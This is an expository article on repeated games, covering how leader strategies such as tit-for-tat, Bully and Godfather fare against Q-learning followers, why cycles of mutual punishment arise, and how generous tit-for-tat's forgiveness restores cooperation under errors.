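# Cycles of mutual punishment between leader and follower strategies in repeated games, and how forgiveness breaks them

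## Repeated games, leaders and followers

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can base its next action on what has happened so far. Repetition lets a player make threats without communicating, by cooperating while the other cooperates and retaliating when the other stops. This kind of strategy can steer a self-interested opponent towards an outcome that is good for both. But if the opponent makes a mistake, learns slowly or has demands of its own, retaliation can provoke more retaliation, and both players then earn less than they would have by cooperating. Forgiveness, which means leaving some offences unpunished, can end this cycle, but an opponent may exploit it.

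In United States spectrum auctions, telecommunications companies bid for many radio licences at once, and the law treats an explicit agreement about who gets what as collusion. A tacit agreement can still hold, because if one company bids for a licence its rival wants, the rival may bid up the price of a licence the first company wants. Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, started from these auctions and asked how one computer program could lead another by threats alone.

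### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the game that the players repeat. In each round, all players simultaneously choose one action each from a finite set, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of play.

Comparing strategies requires some way of adding up an endless stream of payoffs. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, describe the two usual ones. The average payoff is the long-run mean per round. The discounted average payoff gives less weight to later rounds:

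(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here rₜ is the payoff in round t, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the result on the same scale as the payoffs of a single round. Economists usually interpret γ as patience, but it can equally be the probability that the game continues for another round. Burkov and Chaib-draa find the second interpretation more natural for artificial agents, since a machine always has some chance of breaking down.

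### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Littman and Stone used these payoffs, and *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) still uses them. Defection earns a player more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A best response is whatever earns a player the most against a given behaviour of the opponent, so defection is the best response to either action. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual defection,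 which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* adds a condition to the definition: twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector. The payoffs here meet this condition, since 6 exceeds 5. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 per round, which is better than if both always defected but worse than if both always cooperated.

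Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. It became famous in 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the game and tit-for-tat won both.

### Why threats can work

A punishment can push an opponent's average payoff no lower than its security level, the average payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma this level is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1, and an opponent who always defects holds the player to at most 1. Other games may require a punisher to randomize. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example in which a player's security level is 0, but an opponent that sticks to either one of its two actions leaves that player with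 1. The opponent can hold the player to 0 only by choosing between the two actions at random, for instance with equal probability.

Now suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. It gains 2 at once and loses 3 a round later, which leaves it worse off whenever γ is above 2/3. A player who defects forever gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worse than cooperating whenever γ is above 1/2. Cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat for a sufficiently patient player, and two such players using tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium where each gets 3 per round.

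The folk theorem generalizes the point. If the players discount the future little enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its security level can be the average payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states this version before its own results. In the proof, everyone plays the actions that produce the desired payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold it to its security level forever, so it loses more than it gained by deviating. It matters that the game has no end, or at least no known end. If both players know which round of the prisoner's dilemma is the last, they will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

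Punishing can hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to make the punishment mutual and temporary. After any deviation, both players hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating. If either stops punishing early, the count restarts. The punishment ends because both players know the schedule, which tit-for-tat lacks. Rasmusen points out that a patient tit-for-tat player would do better to ignore the other's first defection than to retaliate, so a rational player would not want to carry out the threat.

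Two limits of the folk theorem matter for cases in which punishment gets out of hand. The theorem describes players who are already in equilibrium, where nobody deviates and threats are never carried out, but it doesn't explain how players with no prior understanding would get there. It also supports many outcomes, including permanent mutual defection, and gives two players no reason to settle on the same one.

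### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone call a strategy a follower if it tries to maximize its own payoff assuming its behaviour does not affect the opponent. A leader accounts for the opponent's adaptation and tries to shape it. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) describes the usual form of leader, which has a target outcome, either a pair of actions or a sequence of pairs, for both players to play. It plays its part as long as the opponent does, and retaliates against deviations to make them unprofitable. Tit-for-tat is a leader whose target is mutual cooperation. Godfather, one of Littman and Stone's two leaders, extends the idea to other games. Their other leader, Bully, makes no threats and keeps playing the action that gives it the highest payoff once the opponent has adapted.

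*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) studies a leader that declares its whole strategy in advance to a follower, which then plays a best response. The leader can secure mutual cooperation by threatening to defect for the rest of the game, but the paper also shows that a leader can often do better still at the follower's expense.

Some papers use "leader" and "follower" in another sense. In *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026), the leader moves first within each round and the follower sees that move before choosing. In Littman and Stone's sense, both players choose simultaneously, and the leader influences the other only through its pattern of play over time.

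### Q-learning as a follower

The follower in many of these experiments is Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error which actions pay. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for each state x it can be in and each action a it can take there. The entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state x, receives payoff r and arrives in state y, it revises that one entry:

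Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(y, b)]

The maximum runs over all actions b available in y. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. At 0.1, the value Littman and Stone used, the learner keeps nine tenths of the old estimate. The discount factor γ, which they set to 0.9, sets how much future payoffs count. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so learners also explore. Littman and Stone's learners chose an action at random with probability 0.1 in each round. An opponent cannot tell such a random choice from a mistake or a deliberate deviation.

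Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the payoffs and the moves between states follow fixed probabilities. An opponent that is also learning breaks the last condition. Q-learning is still a natural follower, because it treats the opponent as part of an unchanging environment even when the opponent is learning.

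The way a learner's states are defined affects what it can learn. Littman and Stone compared two versions. Q0 has a single state and therefore no memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, its table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Q1 uses its own last action as its state, so its table has four entries.

A small calculation shows how the difference matters against tit-for-tat. Suppose both of Q0's entries are 20, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and Q0 defects once to explore while tit-for-tat is still cooperating. It receives 5, and the entry for defecting rises to 20.3. That entry is now the higher one, so Q0 defects again. Tit-for-tat now defects too, so the payoff is only 1, but it takes three such rounds to bring the entry just below 20. Q0 then cooperates while tit-for-tat is still punishing its last defection, and receives 0. This lowers the entry for cooperating to 19.8,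 even though the punishment was for defecting and only cooperating could have ended it. Q0 goes back to defecting just as tit-for-tat returns to cooperating, and receives 5 again.

Q1 avoids this confusion because it records the 0 under "cooperating after having defected". The low value of that state then feeds back, through the maximum in the update rule, into the estimate for the initial defection. With γ at 0.9 and ignoring exploration, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 30 in total, while a single defection followed by a return to cooperation is worth 29.3. Q1 can learn this small difference, but Q0 has no way to represent it.

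### Two followers together

When two followers play each other, each looks for the best response to the other's current behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to any behaviour that doesn't depend on the opponent's moves. Littman and Stone paired their Q-learners in every combination for 30,000 rounds, and the average payoff over the last 5,000 was between about 1.16 and 1.20. Most of the excess over 1, the payoff for mutual defection, comes from exploration, since two players who each defect in a random 95% of rounds average 1.15. The repeated game has better equilibria, but agents that simply maximize their own reward have great difficulty reaching them, as *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also observes.

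Later work qualifies this result. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, learners without memory have only one stable long-run result when exploration is rare but never stops: the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In their simulations, however, the time needed to reach it grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor, so cooperation could last a very long time first. Memory makes a larger difference. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, gave each learner a memory of both players' last actions, which is more than Q1 has. They found ranges of payoffs and learning parameters in which the pair spends most of its time on cooperative strategies, even though neither learner ever stops exploring. Two followers therefore do not always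 do badly, but learners as simple as Q0 and Q1 do in this game, and a leader can prevent this.

### How punishment becomes mutual

A mutual punishment cycle is a run of play in which each punishment provokes or prolongs another, so that both players earn less than they would at the target outcome. How a player can end the cycle depends on how the opponent responds. Such a cycle can start in any of four ways.

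The simplest cause of a cycle of mutual punishment is a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and nothing in their strategies ends the cycle. Generous tit-for-tat addresses this problem by sometimes letting a defection go unpunished.

A second source is a learner that cannot perceive the threat. Q0 is the clearest example, but Crandall notes that many learning algorithms struggle to perceive a leader's punishments because of how they represent the state of the game. The learner keeps deviating because it never connects its deviations to the punishments, so the leader keeps punishing it.

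Two leaders with different targets can also end up punishing each other. Each treats the other's preferred outcome as a deviation and waits for the other to adapt. Littman and Stone gave no results for leaders playing each other, but they warned that such pairs can do badly because both assume the opponent will adjust.

The last source is a misjudged deviation, where a leader punishes something that did it little or no harm. A defection is unmistakable in the prisoner's dilemma, but when a round consists of many moves and chance affects the payoffs, a departure from the target may be harmless, and a leader that punishes every departure will start needless conflicts. Crandall's leaders therefore retaliate only when a deviation has substantially lowered their own payoff, and he notes that more leniency can sometimes eliminate "cycles of unnecessary punishment".

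## A retaliating leader against Q-learning opponents

Whether a leader's threats work depends on what its opponent can learn from punishment. Littman and Stone examined this in 2001 by pairing two leaders, Bully and Godfather, with the Q-learners Q0 and Q1. Godfather got Q1 to cooperate in all four games they tried, but it failed with Q0 in two of them.

Stone and Littman's slides on the same work, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, give an example of the kind of threat they had in mind. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million, while A and B compete for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. Because the bid for licence 63 ends in 37, A can tell why B has suddenly bid on licence 37.

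The paper reduces this situation to a small auction that two players repeat every day. Two items are each worth $4 to either player, and bids range from $1 to $3. A player who bids alone on an item gets it for $1 and gains $3. If both players bid on it, the price rises to $3 and the winner is random, so each expects to gain $0.50. One player can bid on item A or on both items, and the other can bid on item B or on both. If each bids on one item, each gains $3. If both bid on both items, each expects to gain $1. If only one player bids on both, that player expects to gain $3.50 and the other expects $0.50. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means leaving one item to the other player.

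### Bully and Godfather

Bully chooses one action and plays it in every round. Let M₁(i, j) be the leader's payoff and M₂(i, j) the follower's when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. For each action i, Bully computes the follower's best response j*(i), the action j that maximizes M₂(i, j). It then plays the i that maximizes M₁(i, j*(i)). If the follower has several best responses to i, Bully uses the one that gives the leader the lowest payoff. Bully is what economists call a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and lets the other respond.

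Stone and Littman give an example, with the leader choosing the row and its payoff first in each cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The follower's best response to row 1 is column 3, which gives the leader 6. Its best response to row 2 is column 2, which gives the leader only 2. Bully therefore plays row 1, although the largest payoff in the table, 9, is in row 2.

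Godfather is for cases where the follower's best response is bad for the leader. Suppose the follower's payoff in the top left cell is 4 instead of 2. The follower now answers row 1 with column 1, which leaves the leader with 1, so Bully does best by playing row 2, for a payoff of 2. If the leader could get the follower to play column 3 against row 1, the leader would get 6 and the follower would get 3.

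Littman and Stone call a pair of actions a targetable pair if it gives each player more than its security level. In the changed game the security levels are 2 for the leader and about 2.71 for the follower, and the only targetable pair is row 1 with column 3. Godfather picks a targetable pair, if there is one, and plays its own part in the first round. In each later round, it plays its part again if the follower played its part in the round before. Otherwise it holds the follower to its security level for that round, which in this game means playing row 1 with probability 4/7 and row 2 with probability 3/7. The strategy is named after the film because it makes its opponent "an offer it can't refuse". If a game has no targetable pair, a leader may still be able to use threats to sustain a fixed sequence of two pairs, which in symmetric games means taking turns.

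Godfather's threat caps the payoff of a follower that deviates every round, but it is less effective against one that deviates every other round. In the example, the follower can get 4 by playing column 1 while Godfather plays row 1, then an expected 2.57 by playing column 3 during the punishment, after which Godfather returns to row 1. The follower averages 3.29 per round, more than the 3 it would get by complying, while Godfather's average falls from 6 to 4.14. The follower can exploit Godfather in this game because the punishment is too small to cancel the gain from deviating. In the four games of the experiments, one round of punishment outweighs that gain for a learner as patient as the ones tested.

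Punishing can also lower Godfather's own payoff, because Godfather chooses the punishment that hurts the follower most, even if another action would give it a better payoff. Both leaders need the follower's payoffs as well as their own, whereas a Q-learner needs neither in advance.

### Four games and four pairings

All four games have two actions per player, and mutual cooperation always gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1. The games differ only in the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In deadlock, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator 2, so cooperating is always better and there is no conflict. The other two games are less clear-cut.

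In the assurance game, each player does best by matching the other's choice:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, each player does best by choosing the opposite:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

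The name refers to two drivers who speed towards each other, where the one who swerves loses face and both crash if neither does.

In each of the four games, mutual cooperation is the only targetable pair and defection is the punishment, so Godfather plays tit-for-tat. Bully cooperates in deadlock and assurance, and defects in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times, with the same 30,000 rounds and the same learner settings (γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, exploration 0.1) as for their pairs of Q-learners. The leaders' average payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds were:

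| Game | Bully against Q0 | Bully against Q1 | Godfather against Q0 | Godfather against Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.950 | 2.950 | 2.808 | 2.805 |
| Assurance | 2.850 | 2.850 | 1.387 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.383 | 2.947 |
| Chicken | 3.375 | 3.374 | 2.849 | 2.948 |

Godfather's results against Q1 are almost exactly what one would expect from a learner that always cooperates except when it explores. Half of Q1's random choices happen to be cooperation anyway, so such a learner defects in 5% of rounds. Godfather copies it one round later. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives Godfather an average of

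0.95² × 3 + 0.05 × 0.95 × (5 + 0) + 0.05² × 1 ≈ 2.95

and the same calculation reproduces the other three figures in that column. Q1 had learned to cooperate, and the missing 0.05 was the result of its own experiments.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather averaged 1.383 against Q0, which implies that Q0 cooperated in only about 13% to 19% of rounds, and exploration alone accounts for 5%. The result also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.324. Stone and Littman describe Godfather as luring Q0 into cooperation for short periods. In the assurance game, Godfather did no better against Q0 than another Q0 did, which averaged 1.431. The standard deviation there was 0.683, so some runs must have ended very differently from others. If roughly a fifth of the runs settled on cooperation and the rest on defection, the average and spread would be about the same as these.

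In assurance, Bully plays exactly as Godfather would if it forgave everything, and it earned 2.850 against Q0, about twice as much as Godfather. Even in deadlock, where the learners needed no persuading, Godfather answered each random defection with one of its own. This usually earned it 0 instead of 3, and overall it earned about 0.14 less per round than Bully. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a leader that always cooperated would invite defection.

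### Why Q1 learns to cooperate

Godfather's next action depends only on Q1's last action, which is exactly what Q1's state records. Q1 therefore faces a fully observable decision problem with two states, "I cooperated last time" and "I defected last time". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through this reduction for tit-for-tat and stresses that the opponent must be fixed. Godfather meets this condition because its rule never changes.

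What Q1 has to learn in the prisoner's dilemma is the small difference between steady cooperation, worth 30 at γ = 0.9, and a single defection followed by a return to cooperation, worth 29.3. The comparison carries over to other payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. The two plans are identical from the third round on, so cooperating is better if R + γR exceeds T + γS, which means

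γ > (T − R) / (R − S)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation deters defection only if the Q-learner's discount factor γ exceeds 2/3. In chicken, γ need only exceed 1/3 because the gain from defecting is smaller. In assurance, no threat is needed because a defector immediately gets 2 instead of 3.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derived formulas for all the values that a learner of this kind should reach against tit-for-tat. With Littman and Stone's payoffs and γ at 0.9, Q1's table should approach these numbers:

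| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last time** | 30 | 29.3 |
| **Defected last time** | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperation has the higher value in both rows. The second row matters because Q1 keeps exploring and therefore sometimes defects by accident. After an accidental defection, Q1 cooperates and gets a payoff of 0 while Godfather punishes it, and both cooperate again in the next round. If Q1 instead copied its opponent's last action, as Godfather does, it would respond to the punishment by defecting again.

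Q1 can also escape mutual defection. Suppose it has experienced only mutual defection, so it values continued defection at 1 / 0.1 = 10. If it cooperates once and then goes back to defecting, it gets 0, then 5 from a Godfather that has resumed cooperating, and 1 in each later round. That is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.6, so cooperating is better than continued defection even before Q1 has experienced mutual cooperation. Q1's memory makes this possible because it stores the 5 under "defecting after having cooperated", and the update rule passes that value back to the earlier choice to cooperate.

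What Q1 learns depends on how patient it is. According to Usui and Ueda's formulas, the best response to Godfather in the prisoner's dilemma is to alternate between defecting and cooperating if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always defect if γ is below 1/4. For γ = 0.6, Garrido-Merchán gives a value of about 7.81 for alternating, starting with a defection, and 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 for constant cooperation. A leader that answered the first defection by defecting forever would deter a learner with any γ above 1/2. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the length of the punishment, which lasts only one round in tit-for-tat. So a less patient learner could predict Godfather's retaliation correctly and still do better by defecting every other round.

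### Why Q0 misreads the punishment

Godfather responds one round late and Q0 has no memory, so Q0 can associate cooperation with the penalty for an earlier defection. It can likewise associate defection with the reward for an earlier return to cooperation.

Suppose Q0 has been defecting for a long time in the prisoner's dilemma, with an entry of 10 for defecting and 9.5 for cooperating. It now cooperates once to explore. Godfather is still answering the previous defection, so Q0 gets 0 and the entry for cooperating falls to

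0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.45

In the next round Godfather cooperates, as promised. But Q0 has gone back to its preferred action and is defecting. It gets 5, and the entry for defecting rises to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.4

One attempt at cooperation almost doubled the gap between the two entries, from 0.5 to 0.95, because Godfather rewarded the cooperation but Q0 credited that reward to defection.

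Raising the discount factor γ does not lead Q0 to cooperate. Q0 has a single state, so the future-payoff term in its update, γ max Q, is the same whichever action it takes. Over time, only the average immediate payoffs separate the Q-values of the two actions. If Godfather cooperates in a fraction p of rounds, defecting earns Q0 an average of 5p + (1 − p) and cooperating earns 3p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, whatever the value of γ. Q0 compares the two actions as if Godfather's behaviour were fixed, although its own choices determine p.

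The same calculation for the other two games explains most of the results:

| Game | Apparent advantage of defecting for Q0 |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 + p |
| Assurance | 1 − 2p |
| Chicken | p − 1/2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting looks better to Q0 whatever Godfather does. Q0 still cooperates from time to time because it updates its value estimate for an action only when it plays that action. During a punishment, its estimate for defecting can fall below an old estimate for cooperating.

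In the assurance game, defecting has the higher expected payoff for Q0 if Godfather cooperates in less than half of the rounds. When Q0 mostly defects, Godfather mostly defects in return, so defecting remains Q0's better choice. Cooperation, once established, sustains itself in the same way, which is why results differ so much between runs. Bully avoids this problem by always cooperating, whatever Q0 does.

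In chicken, by contrast, the more Godfather punishes, the more attractive cooperation becomes to Q0, because a player facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Q0 therefore learns to cooperate without any model of the threat. Retaliation can steer a memoryless learner if complying is also the best reply to the punishment, as it is in chicken. In assurance and the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a punishing defection is to defect as well.

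Later work suggests that tuning the learner does little to fix this. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied a memoryless Q-learner against a slower, random version of tit-for-tat that is either cooperative or punishing in each round. When the learner cooperates, a cooperative opponent starts punishing with probability 0.01 and a punishing one stops with probability 0.05. When the learner defects, a cooperative opponent starts punishing with probability 0.05 and a punishing one never stops. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 and 0.5 for unequal choices), constant cooperation would earn an average of 1.75 per round. The learner, starting from defection, earned between 1.07 and 1.26 across twelve combinations of learning rate and exploration.

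Compte calls the problem a Q-trap. Once the learner's estimate for cooperating has fallen far enough, cooperating occasionally only confirms that it is the worse action. To escape, the learner must cooperate often enough to get the opponent to cooperate again, and then several more times while the opponent is cooperative. Faster learning and more exploration make escape more likely, but they also make the learner quicker to abandon cooperation afterwards. Compte's remedy is to bias the learner so that it cooperates unless its estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating by some margin. He finds that when two Q-learners play each other, each can have an incentive to adopt such a bias.

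### Recurring defection in chicken

In chicken, Godfather averaged 2.849 against Q0 (standard deviation 0.010), and two Q1 learners averaged 2.868 against each other (standard deviation 0.015). Both pairs were consistently close to mutual cooperation, which surprised Littman and Stone because Q0 cannot respond to a threat, and Q1 cannot make one, since its actions don't depend on what its opponent does. Most other pairs of learners averaged around 2.5 with large variation, because one player, at random, ended up defecting while the other gave way.

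Littman and Stone reported a preliminary finding that cooperation in the two surprising pairs was not stable. A learner would cooperate for a while and then try defecting, which gave a high payoff at first because the opponent was still cooperating. Then Godfather punished it, or the other Q1 adapted, and the payoff dropped. The learner went back to cooperating, and the cycle repeated every few dozen rounds.

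The expression p − 1/2 explains why neither cooperation nor defection lasts between Q0 and Godfather. While Godfather cooperates most of the time, Q0 estimates a higher value for defecting. As Q0 defects more, so does Godfather, and p falls until Q0 estimates a higher value for cooperating. With these settings, a learner whose estimates favour cooperating still defects at random about once in 20 rounds, so a cycle of a few dozen rounds contains only a few random defections.

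This cycle is mild. Godfather's average implies that Q0 defected in at most about 15% of rounds, and Godfather earned only 0.1 less per round than it did with Q1. Each punishment pushed Q0 back towards cooperating, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma Godfather's defections gave Q0 further reason to defect, which prolonged the punishment.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, later analysed cycles between two learners like Q0 mathematically, assuming that each learning step is vanishingly small. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, such a pair may settle into an equilibrium of the stage game or cycle without end, depending on the payoffs and the learners' starting estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cycle has four phases. Both players cooperate at first, until exploration makes defecting attractive to one of them.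 Its defections lower the other's estimates. Play then switches between mutual cooperation and one player exploiting the other. When the exploited player's estimates have fallen far enough, it starts to defect too, which leads both back to cooperation.

In a simulated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player 3 and mutual defection paid each 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The two learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, well above the equilibrium payoff of 1. But Wunder and colleagues started them with estimates high enough to keep the cycle going, and low starting estimates led to permanent defection. Littman and Stone's pairs of Q0 learners, playing for somewhat different payoffs, ended close to mutual defection.

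### Leading an unknown opponent

Littman and Stone's learners were very simple, even for 2001. Each had a table of two or four numbers and faced one opponent that followed a fixed rule in a two-action game. The experiments show that a threat can fail because the learner's memory is one step too short, but not how a learner with a longer memory, or one that models its opponent, would respond to the same leader. It was also clear in these games what counted as a deviation and who had committed it.

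Godfather is not necessarily the best strategy against these learners. Littman and Stone suggest that another leader might do better against Q0 in the prisoner's dilemma by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for several rounds and then teaching it again. Such a leader would need to know Q0's exact update rule and settings. They considered computing a best response to Q-learning very difficult and did not attempt it.

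A follower may also gain by convincingly seeming unable to understand threats, because a leader has no reason to threaten an opponent that cannot recognize the effects of its own actions. In chicken, Bully earned about 3.37 by defecting until the learner gave way, which left the learner with slightly less than 1.5. If a player can convince a rational opponent that it will always defect, the opponent will eventually cooperate. Two clever players might therefore each put off learning for as long as possible, which Littman and Stone describe as a game of chicken about who learns first.

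It is therefore unclear which role to take against an unknown opponent. Littman and Stone thought it would be natural to mix the roles, with the balance depending on how the opponent behaves. They offered only predictions for pairs of leaders. In chicken, they predicted that two Bullies would defect forever and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would cooperate, which makes Godfather the safer choice even though Bully earns more against learners. Two Godfathers would cooperate because they have the same target and both start by playing their part of it. This prediction assumes that neither ever plays the wrong action by mistake, and in these experiments only the learners made random moves.

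## Two tit-for-tat players after a single mistake

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is the same strategy as tit-for-tat. Once one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, only another mistake can restore cooperation. Suppose that in every round each player has a small probability ε, the error rate, of playing the opposite of its intended action, and that the other player sees only the action played.

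### How one defection echoes

Here player A defects by mistake in round 2, and nobody makes another mistake:

| Round | Player A | Player B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, B punishes A's mistake while A is already cooperating again. A then punishes B for the punishment, and the cycle repeats without end. Each player averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

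The alternation lasts until the next error. In each round of it, one player intends to defect and the other intends to cooperate. If the player that intends to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and the cycle ends. If the player that intends to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect, and they keep defecting because each copies the other. These two errors are equally likely. Mutual defection also lasts until someone errs, but that error only brings back the alternation. With ε at 0.01, one of the players errs about once in 50 rounds, so each pattern typically lasts for dozens of rounds.

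### Why a tiny error rate is enough

Over a long game, errors keep moving the pair between mutual cooperation, alternating defection and mutual defection. A single error always leads from mutual cooperation or mutual defection to the alternation, and from the alternation to either of the others with equal probability. The pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The alternation consists of two outcomes, A exploiting B and B exploiting A, so all four outcomes of the stage game are equally frequent. (Rounds in which both players err at once do not upset this balance.) The average payoff is

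(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

This result does not depend on the error rate. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Two players who never err each get 3 per round, but if they err even once in a million rounds, their long-run average falls to 2.25.

What ε does determine is how soon the damage appears. The probability that a given player cooperates in round t is

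1/2 + 1/2 (1 − 2ε)ᵗ

If each move has a 1% chance of error (ε = 0.01), the probability that a given player cooperates falls to 75% by round 34 and to 57% by round 100. If errors are rare and the game is short, they may do tit-for-tat players little harm.

Most of the loss comes from mutual defection rather than the alternating echo. Compared with cooperation, each player loses 0.5 per round when they alternate and 2 per round when both defect. The players alternate half the time and both defect a quarter of the time, so alternation contributes 0.25 to the average loss of 0.75 per round and mutual defection contributes 0.5. Repairing the echo quickly also leaves less time for a second error to turn it into mutual defection.

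### Generous tit-for-tat

Molander found that some unconditional generosity remedies the problem, and that a player can be this generous without risking exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat makes this generosity a rule. It cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability f, the forgiveness rate. Ordinary tit-for-tat has f = 0, and a player with f = 1 always cooperates.

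Consider again a single mistake by A, this time between two generous players. B forgives it with probability f, and then both are cooperating again. With probability 1 − f, B defects, and A faces the same choice one round later. The probability of exactly k further defections is therefore (1 − f)ᵏ f, and their expected number is

(1 − f) / f

If each player forgives a defection with probability f, a single mistake leads to an average of 1/f − 1 retaliatory defections, which is 2 when f is 1/3 and 9 when f is 0.1. Each defection, including the original mistake, lowers the players' combined payoff for that round from 6 to 5. One mistake therefore reduces their total payoff by an average of 1/f, which is 3 when f is 1/3 and 10 when f is 0.1.

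The long-run effect takes one more step. Let p be a player's chance of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated, and q its chance after the opponent has defected. If both players use the same rule and each cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, then x must satisfy

x = px + q(1 − x)

which gives

x = q / (1 − p + q)

Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derive this as a special case of a formula for two players with different rules. For generous tit-for-tat with errors, p is 1 − ε. The value of q is f(1 − ε) + (1 − f)ε, because the player may cooperate either on purpose or by mistake. In the long run the two players' actions in any one round are independent, as *Direct Reciprocity* shows, so with the payoffs used here each earns 1 + 3x − x² per round. At an error rate of 0.01 the results are:

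| Forgiveness rate f | Expected further defections after one error | Long-run cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end without another error | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.66 | 2.55 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 2.91 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.99 |

Most of the gain in payoff comes from a small amount of forgiveness. Raising the forgiveness rate f from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 to the average payoff, and raising it further to 1/3 adds only 0.06. When the error rate ε is low, each player defects in roughly a fraction ε/f of rounds, so forgiveness has to be frequent relative to errors to keep defection rare. At an error rate of 0.1, a forgiveness rate of 1/3 yields a cooperation rate of only 0.79.

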